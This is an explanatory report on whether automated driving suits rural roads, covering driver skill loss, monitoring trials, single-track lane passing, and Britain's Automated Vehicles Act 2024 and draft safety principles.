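Drivers get almost no practice at any of these tasks on a motorway, with or without automation, because the lanes are wide, the surface is sealed and nobody has to pull out across oncoming traffic. Someone who automates only motorway miles therefore gets as much practice on country roads as before. They do lose motorway practice at holding a line, choosing a speed and scanning ahead, some of which probably carries over to other roads.

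The loss is likely to be greater with a system such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also drives at junctions and on bends. People who use it everywhere may go months without judging a gap in traffic, and misjudging one is dangerous. If traffic is moving at 55 mph, a driver who thinks a car is 184 m away when it is 147 m away has a gap of six seconds instead of 7.5. On a bend of 200 m radius, entering at 65 mph instead of 55 raises the sideways acceleration from 3.0 to 4.2 m/s², which may be more than the grip on loose gravel allows.

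A person who has always lived on a gravel road has thousands of miles of practice to fall back on. The driver most at risk is probably one who learned in a city, commutes on a motorway under automation and visits the countryside twice a year. That driver would be inexperienced on rural roads even without automation, but automation may lead them to attempt roads they would otherwise have avoided or driven slowly.

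### Familiar and unfamiliar roads

Familiar roads have their own dangers. *The influence of memory on driving behavior* (Colonna, Intini and colleagues, 2016) found that people drove faster on a two-lane rural road as they repeated it over several days. *Route familiarity breeds inattention* (Yanko and Spalek, 2013) found that, in a simulator, drivers who knew the route responded more slowly to hazards. Familiarity and automation could therefore make drivers inattentive for the same reason, which is that nothing has gone wrong before.

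Visitors may watch more carefully than local drivers, but they don't know which crest hides a junction. Yannis, Golias and Papadimitriou (2007), in *Accident risk of foreign drivers in various road environments*, found a higher crash risk among foreign drivers in Greece than among Greek drivers. That difference reflects unfamiliar rules, signs and driving habits as well as unfamiliar roads, so it probably overstates the effect of an unfamiliar road on someone from the next county.

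Automation could remove a visitor's main protection, which is slowing down when unsure. A nervous driver slows before a blind bend without having to work out why. A car set to cruise at 55 mph slows only if its map or software makes it, and otherwise the driver must notice that it hasn't slowed before stepping in. Reagan and colleagues call for research on whether knowing the route changes how people adapt to automation. Their trial and Cooper's both recruited commuters and analysed only motorway-type roads, so the results cannot show whether it does on country lanes.

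### Training, manual practice and monitoring

Training drivers about a system's limits is the cheapest remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Groups A and B in the Volvo trial had a briefing that stressed the automation's limits, then tried it with a researcher beside them. Group C heard more about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it first. Only Group C's drivers were distracted from the start. That fits the idea that first impressions matter, but Group C also had newer software and did far more driving, and Reagan and colleagues could not separate these influences.

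Knowing an automated system's limits does not seem to protect drivers much on its own. In Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment, drivers who knew the limits still hit an obstacle they were looking at. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* reports similar results for novices who learned to use automation over three weekly sessions. Displays of the system's limits improved some of what they knew but had little effect on how they drove in risky events. Training that includes a failure might work better. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023) describes how airline instructors routinely add faults to simulator sessions so that pilots practise diagnosing the problem as well as flying. Motorists would need somewhere safe to do the same, such as a simulator or a closed track.

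Regular manual driving is sensible but has no measured benefit for motorists. The airlines' trade association, IATA, recommends that pilots regularly fly by hand because continuous automation could degrade their ability to recover an aircraft. The drivers in Cooper's study had a day without automation every week, but the researchers used it to compare behaviour and did not test whether it preserved skill. The choice of road probably matters as much as the number of hours. Turning automation off on the motorway every Friday would give a driver practice at steering, but staying competent on country lanes requires driving on them manually.

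Driver monitoring has the best evidence of the three, though for the narrower problem of attention. In the Tesla trial, escalated warnings per mile fell by an estimated 64% in a month, and lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. These figures are uncertain because the trial had only 14 drivers, one of whom was responsible for most of the lockouts. The trial also had no comparison group without warnings. The drivers looked away more often around the silent reminders, so the warnings shortened their lapses but did not prevent them.

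The Volvo results also show that hands-on-wheel warnings can miss distraction. Group C had the most insistent warnings, and its drivers took their hands off the wheel for only about four seconds at a time with Pilot Assist, compared with 11 for group A in the second fortnight. But group C's drivers still spent a third of their time on other things. Mueller and colleagues suggest that earlier reminders and faster escalation would leave less opportunity for this, but say the idea needs testing. In the Tesla trial, if the driver didn't respond to a silent reminder, it took an average of 13 seconds to escalate, during which a car at 55 mph travels about 320 m.

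## Britain's dispute over self-driving cars in the countryside

In Britain, much of the political argument for automated vehicles in the countryside is about people who can't drive, unlike the volunteers in those trials. In October 2026 Andrew Griffith, the Conservative opposition's economic spokesman, said rural areas were an important place to use self-driving vehicles because buses there had all but disappeared. Amanda Stretton, a motoring journalist and former racing driver, called the idea nonsense, saying that such vehicles need good roads with clear signs and markings, which the countryside often lacks. Dagens PS reported both remarks in Swedish, taking Stretton's from Yahoo Finance, and summarised her reasons without quoting them.

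Griffith represents Arundel and South Downs in West Sussex, which *Andrew Griffith*, a profile on the site Politics.co.uk, describes as affluent and largely rural.

### People without a car or a bus

Almost 10 million people live in rural areas, according to the Department for Transport's *Future transport supporting rural transport innovation*, a guide for rural councils. They travel much farther than people in towns, and they live so spread out that bus companies struggle to make money serving them. A witness told a House of Commons committee that poor health or failing eyesight can force older people to stop driving, and that relying on public transport is then a problem in rural areas. The MP for South Norfolk writes in LabourList's *Rural road safety is not a remote issue* (2026) that buses in his constituency are infrequent and unpredictable, and that driving is part of daily life.

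In the undated government speech *Driverless vehicles the uses and benefits*, a minister argued that a truly driverless bus could transform rural transport, because the driver is a major part of the cost. A village bus with six passengers has to cover a full day's wage from six fares. Without that wage, an operator could afford to run smaller vehicles more often. But the operator saves the wage only when no staff member has to ride along, and the Iowa shuttle never reached that stage. The operator would also have to spend some of the savings on remote staff and people to retrieve stranded vehicles.

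The same vehicle would also do more good in a village than in a city such as London, where people who can't drive already have buses and trains. Automated taxis may still give older and disabled Londoners more independence, as techUK, a technology trade association, argues.

Griffith's side can also argue that automated vehicles would improve safety, since most of Britain's road deaths happen on rural roads. In South Norfolk alone, eight people died and 45 were seriously injured on the roads in 2024. A vehicle that doesn't rely on a driver who may be drunk, tired or looking at a phone should help most where mistakes are most often fatal.

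Supporters often add that human error contributed to 88% of British collisions. That figure doesn't show how many of those collisions automation would prevent, because software could also misjudge a blind bend and take it too fast.

### Worn paint and trials in London

Some data supports Stretton's complaint about markings. The company Gaist surveyed road markings for the Department for Transport in 2021. Its chief executive, Steve Birdsall, says in *Are Britain's roads ready for autonomous vehicles?* that about 15% of markings on A roads (main roads) were in poor condition, as were nearly half of those on C roads (minor local roads).

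Gaist sells road surveys, and Birdsall proposes a full digital assessment of the nation's roads as the remedy, so he has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious. He says markings have deteriorated since 2021 but gives no newer figures. The gap between road classes is still believable, because councils tend to maintain busy roads first. The figures may understate the problem on the smallest lanes, because they describe the condition of existing markings and leave out lanes that never had any.

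The surfaces are poor too, and filling Britain's potholes would cost almost £17 billion, according to an estimate in GB News' *Labour rejects 'war on motorists conjured up by conspiracies and cranks'*. The South Norfolk MP describes blind bends without markings, overgrown hedges that narrow the lanes, and children walking to school along unlit roads with the national speed limit. He is a Labour politician blaming a Conservative county council, but most rural drivers would recognise the description.

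Birdsall also objects to companies testing in London, because he expects good results there to give a misleading picture of the rest of the country. Lewis (2026), in *Driverless cars in London*, writes that further trials were due in the city throughout 2026, and the trade site TaxiPoint reports that autonomous Uber journeys have started there. Poh and colleagues' tests in unfamiliar districts support Birdsall's objection.

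Poor road markings alone don't justify calling the idea nonsense. Cars that steer by painted lines would struggle on many C roads, but Iowa's shuttle drove an unmarked road by following a map, and Kodiak's trucks work on oilfield roads that have no lines. Better paint also wouldn't help with what may be the hardest problem on a British lane, meeting someone coming the other way.

### Two cars on a single-track lane

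Two cars that are each 2.0 m wide need at least 4 m to pass each other, so they can't pass on a lane 3.0 m wide with a hedge on each side. If an automated car on such a lane meets another car coming round a bend, one of them has to get out of the way.

Under the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to the rules of the road, drivers who meet on a single-track road should pull into a passing place on their left or wait opposite one on their right. They should give way to vehicles coming uphill when they can, and reverse to a passing place if necessary. The two drivers have to work out for themselves which of them reverses.

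Before that, both vehicles have to stop, and because they are approaching each other, each has only about half the distance it can see. If 50 m of lane is visible at the bend, the automated car has 25 m in which to stop. With the half-second delay and loose-surface braking assumed earlier for MapLite, its highest safe speed is about 27 mph. A person who takes 1.5 seconds to react would have to keep to about 21 mph. The legal limit on most such lanes is 60 mph, so the software has to set the car's speed by how far it can see rather than by a speed limit stored in a map.

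Even that may not be enough, because a driver coming the other way at 40 mph would need 67 m to stop and would hit the automated car even if it were standing still 50 m away.

Once both vehicles have stopped, the automated car has to find somewhere to pass. A map might show the official passing places but probably not the field gateway that local people use, so the car would need to have recorded the gaps it passed. If the nearest gaps are 80 m behind the automated car and 30 m behind the other vehicle, the other driver should normally reverse. But if that driver is towing a horse trailer or has three cars waiting behind, it makes more sense for the automated car to reverse. The trailer may be hard to see from the front, and the queue may be round the bend.

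Drivers usually settle who gives way in a few seconds by flashing their headlights, waving or starting to reverse. A flash can mean "come on" or "I'm staying here", and drivers tell which from what the other vehicle does next. Software would have to make the same judgement, and the other driver would have to work out what the automated car was going to do with nobody at the wheel to wave back. If both vehicles wait, they block the lane. A car that always gave way would avoid this, but it might reverse 80 m when the other driver needed to reverse only 10 m, and local drivers would soon learn not to give way to it.

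Reversing is a separate driving task, and the Iowa shuttle could not do it. Backing up 80 m at 5 mph takes 36 seconds. With half a metre to spare on each side, a car pointing one degree off the line of the lane would touch the hedge after 29 m unless it corrected itself. It therefore needs to detect the lane edges behind it about as well as those in front, along with any cyclist or walker who has come up behind. The rear sensors on many cars are designed for parking and may not be good enough. The car then has to pull into the gap without sliding into a ditch and wait until every vehicle has passed, including any hidden behind the first.

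Hedges are a smaller difficulty. Local drivers routinely brush past overhanging branches, but software that treats a branch as a solid obstacle would stop in a passable lane.

None of this looks impossible, because speeds are low once the vehicles have met and a car can take its time. A remote assistant could choose which vehicle reverses, if there is a mobile signal in the lane. Kodiak's trucks already pass one another within inches, though on roads wide enough for two. Evidence that an automated vehicle can reliably reverse along a lane to let a tractor pass would strengthen Griffith's case more than more miles driven in central London.

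A car with a capable driver on board can simply stop and prompt that person to reverse. British law treats such a car differently from one that carries only passengers.

### What counts as self-driving in British law

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which applies in Great Britain, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if its maker intends it to travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally". "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of a traffic infraction. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment is in control and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) would not meet that definition, because its driver has to watch the road.

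The test depends on place and conditions, so the same car can pass on a motorway and fail on a country lane. The Secretary of State for Transport authorises vehicles and must specify where, and in what circumstances, each self-driving feature passes. The operational design domain is therefore set in law, whereas in Florida it was a passage in Tesla's manual that drivers could ignore. *Future Mobility UK Briefing* (2024), from ADEPT, an association of local authority transport directors, argues that regulators must define and control the domain tightly.

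The authorisation must also class each feature as user-in-charge or no-user-in-charge. A user-in-charge feature drives only part of a journey and needs a person on board who can drive the rest. A no-user-in-charge feature drives the whole journey, and everyone on board is a passenger. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* repeats the government's examples of a motorway chauffeur system for the first class and an airport shuttle bus for the second.

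This distinction matters greatly for Griffith's argument because someone who has given up driving due to poor eyesight cannot be a user-in-charge. A car that handles the main road but hands over at the lane is useless to them. They need a no-user-in-charge vehicle that can manage the entire trip, including the last half mile of lane. User-in-charge cars are easier to build and would probably come to rural roads sooner, but they would serve people who can already get about.

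### Before and after a transition demand

A user-in-charge car may have to issue a transition demand, a signal that the person must take control by the end of a set period. The Act doesn't specify the period in seconds. The Secretary of State must set requirements so that, as far as reasonably practicable, the user can perceive the demand and has enough time to prepare and take over. People in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator took up to 25.7 seconds when under no time pressure, so the period could need to be longer than carmakers would like. The car must keep driving itself safely and legally throughout the period. At the end, it must alert the user again and cope safely if the user still does nothing.

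While the feature is driving, including during the transition period, the user-in-charge is not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives. After taking over, the person is a driver again and is responsible for their own driving. But the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects them from blame for something the car did beforehand, as long as their own conduct did not fall below that of a "careful and competent driver in the circumstances".

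For example, a car might hand control to the person inside on a county road while going too fast for a narrow bridge just ahead. The person brakes at once but clips the wall. They have committed no offence if the car's speed caused the collision and a careful driver could have done no better, but they may have committed one if they were still finishing a text message when they hit the wall. The Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, recommended that anyone who ignores the demand to take over should become liable as a driver once the period runs out.

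A user also loses protection if the feature is on outside its authorised places because the user deliberately interfered with the equipment, or knew that someone else had. For example, an owner who fed the car a false position to make it drive itself down a lane would be liable. If the car got its position wrong without any tampering, the owner would not lose protection on this ground.

A company, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for the vehicle itself and must ensure that it keeps passing the self-driving test. If the car commits a traffic infraction, or no longer passes the test everywhere it is authorised to drive, the Secretary of State can suspend, change or withdraw the authorisation. For journeys without a user-in-charge, ministers can also license operators, who would be responsible for detecting and dealing with problems, including a car stuck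 facing a tractor on a single-track lane.

### How good a driver the car must be

The Secretary of State cannot authorise any self-driving vehicle until a Statement of Safety Principles is in force. Lightwood announced a draft to Parliament on 17 June 2026 (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes that self-driving vehicles should be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless.

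In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured that standard and 39% opposed it. In last year's call for evidence, some people thought it too low for vehicles with such good sensors. Others feared that a higher standard would delay vehicles that could save lives, and companies objected that nobody had defined a higher standard that could be measured. One respondent warned that people might drive more aggressively around vehicles they found too cautious, which seems plausible on a country lane.

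The draft describes how a self-driving car should behave and sets no target for crashes. It covers vehicle control, anticipating hazards, obeying the rules, dealing with other road users and adapting to road conditions. This is probably the better approach for rural roads, because an examiner could take a car to a lane and see whether it reverses for a tractor. A crash target would need millions of miles of data, nearly all of it from cities. The consultation paper supports its case with Waymo's figure of 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million American miles, which is very little evidence of how a car would perform on a lane in Norfolk.

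National averages could also hide a rural problem, as Tesla's crash rates could. Suppose a fleet does 90% of its miles in towns and the rest on rural roads. With human drivers, at the British death rates given earlier, the average per billion vehicle miles would be

0.9 × 4.7 + 0.1 × 6.3 ≈ 4.9.

If automation halved the urban rate and doubled the rural one, it would be

0.9 × 2.35 + 0.1 × 12.6 ≈ 3.4.

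Deaths would fall by about 30% overall, but the countryside would become twice as dangerous. Principle 6 of the draft might cover this case. According to Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, the principle is that makers should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. It would help only if regulators treated people on rural roads as a group.

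Principle 10 may be less useful than it sounds. It asks for vehicles designed for the specific characteristics of the "territory" in which they operate, which on a generous reading would include hedges and passing places. But Clinch and Chamberlayne, of the law firm Stewarts, take "territory" to mean a country, and argued in their response that cars should also adapt to the road laws of other countries. On that reading, a car could satisfy the principle by keeping left and recognising British signs. Another principle, on staying within the limits of the authorisation, may matter more in practice, because a car authorised only for main roads has to recognise where the main road ends.

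The draft leaves out the handover to a user-in-charge, which the department intends to cover in other rules. techUK supports the proposed standard but wants more guidance on applying it, and asks regulators to judge behaviour flexibly and in context.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. In October the department was still analysing the responses, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. Parliament must approve the final version. Another consultation, on the wider rules, is due around the turn of the year. The whole system is expected to be working in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Politics could delay it, because Andy Burnham's team was becoming less keen on the rollout in July, shortly before he became prime minister, according to The Next Web's *UK tech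 secretary backs driverless cars as Burnham's team gets cold feet* (2026).

### Who could exclude a road, and who would pay to include it

The law lets the Secretary of State exclude a rural road, most easily by leaving it out of an authorisation, which covers only the places and circumstances it lists. An authorisation could be limited to motorways, to one county, or to roads above a certain width in daylight. If a lane later proved too difficult, the Secretary of State could remove it from the authorisation.

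According to techUK, once national regulators have approved a vehicle's safety, local authorities decide whether to consent to a passenger service. The Act's authorisation rules give councils no similar veto over private cars, even though councils maintain the lanes and know which ones flood.

If a road were excluded from self-driving, drivers could still use partial automation on it, because the authorisation system covers only vehicles that nobody needs to monitor. Some country lanes might therefore be closed to the most capable systems but still open to lane-keeping systems that need painted lines.

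The Act contains no matching power to make a company serve a village. While the bill was in Parliament, Baroness Randerson warned that rural areas might be the last to benefit, according to TaxiPoint's *Autonomous Vehicle Bill*. She proposed reviews of the country's infrastructure, and other amendments called for published strategies on self-driving vehicles in rural areas. Parallel Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill Debate* (2024) records that the government of the day called the reviews unnecessary and responded to the call for rural strategies by citing its existing policy paper.

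The Labour government that followed did not plan to adapt the roads either. Lord Hendy, then a transport minister, said in June 2025 that self-driving vehicles would have to operate safely on existing infrastructure and that he expected no immediate change in maintenance. Road authorities could choose to do more, according to Parallel Parliament's *Driverless Vehicles* (2025), but he announced no funding for it.

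A good argument for this policy is that a council that repaints its lanes now for cars that may arrive in the 2030s will have to paint them again. Rebuilding costs far more than repainting. In the 2024 debate the government said that £8.3 billion would resurface over 5,000 miles of English road, or up to £1.7 million a mile, which no council would spend on a lane with twenty houses. But the places with the worst roads would wait longest, and they often have no bus service.

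Someone would also have to determine which roads are suitable. CIHT, a professional body for highway engineers, suggests that Britain consider a European scheme that grades roads by how much support they give automated vehicles. With a grade for each road, the Secretary of State could use a more precise term than "rural" in an authorisation. Grading the roads would require a national survey, and Gaist would be an obvious bidder for the work.

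A council that wanted to help its residents sooner could start with one route, such as the one from a village to the nearest surgery. An operator could map every passing place on it, find the gaps in mobile coverage and ask for authorisation for that route alone, much as Kodiak began with a few roads in Texas. The council would still have to decide whether the same money would pay for more journeys by minibus with a human driver.
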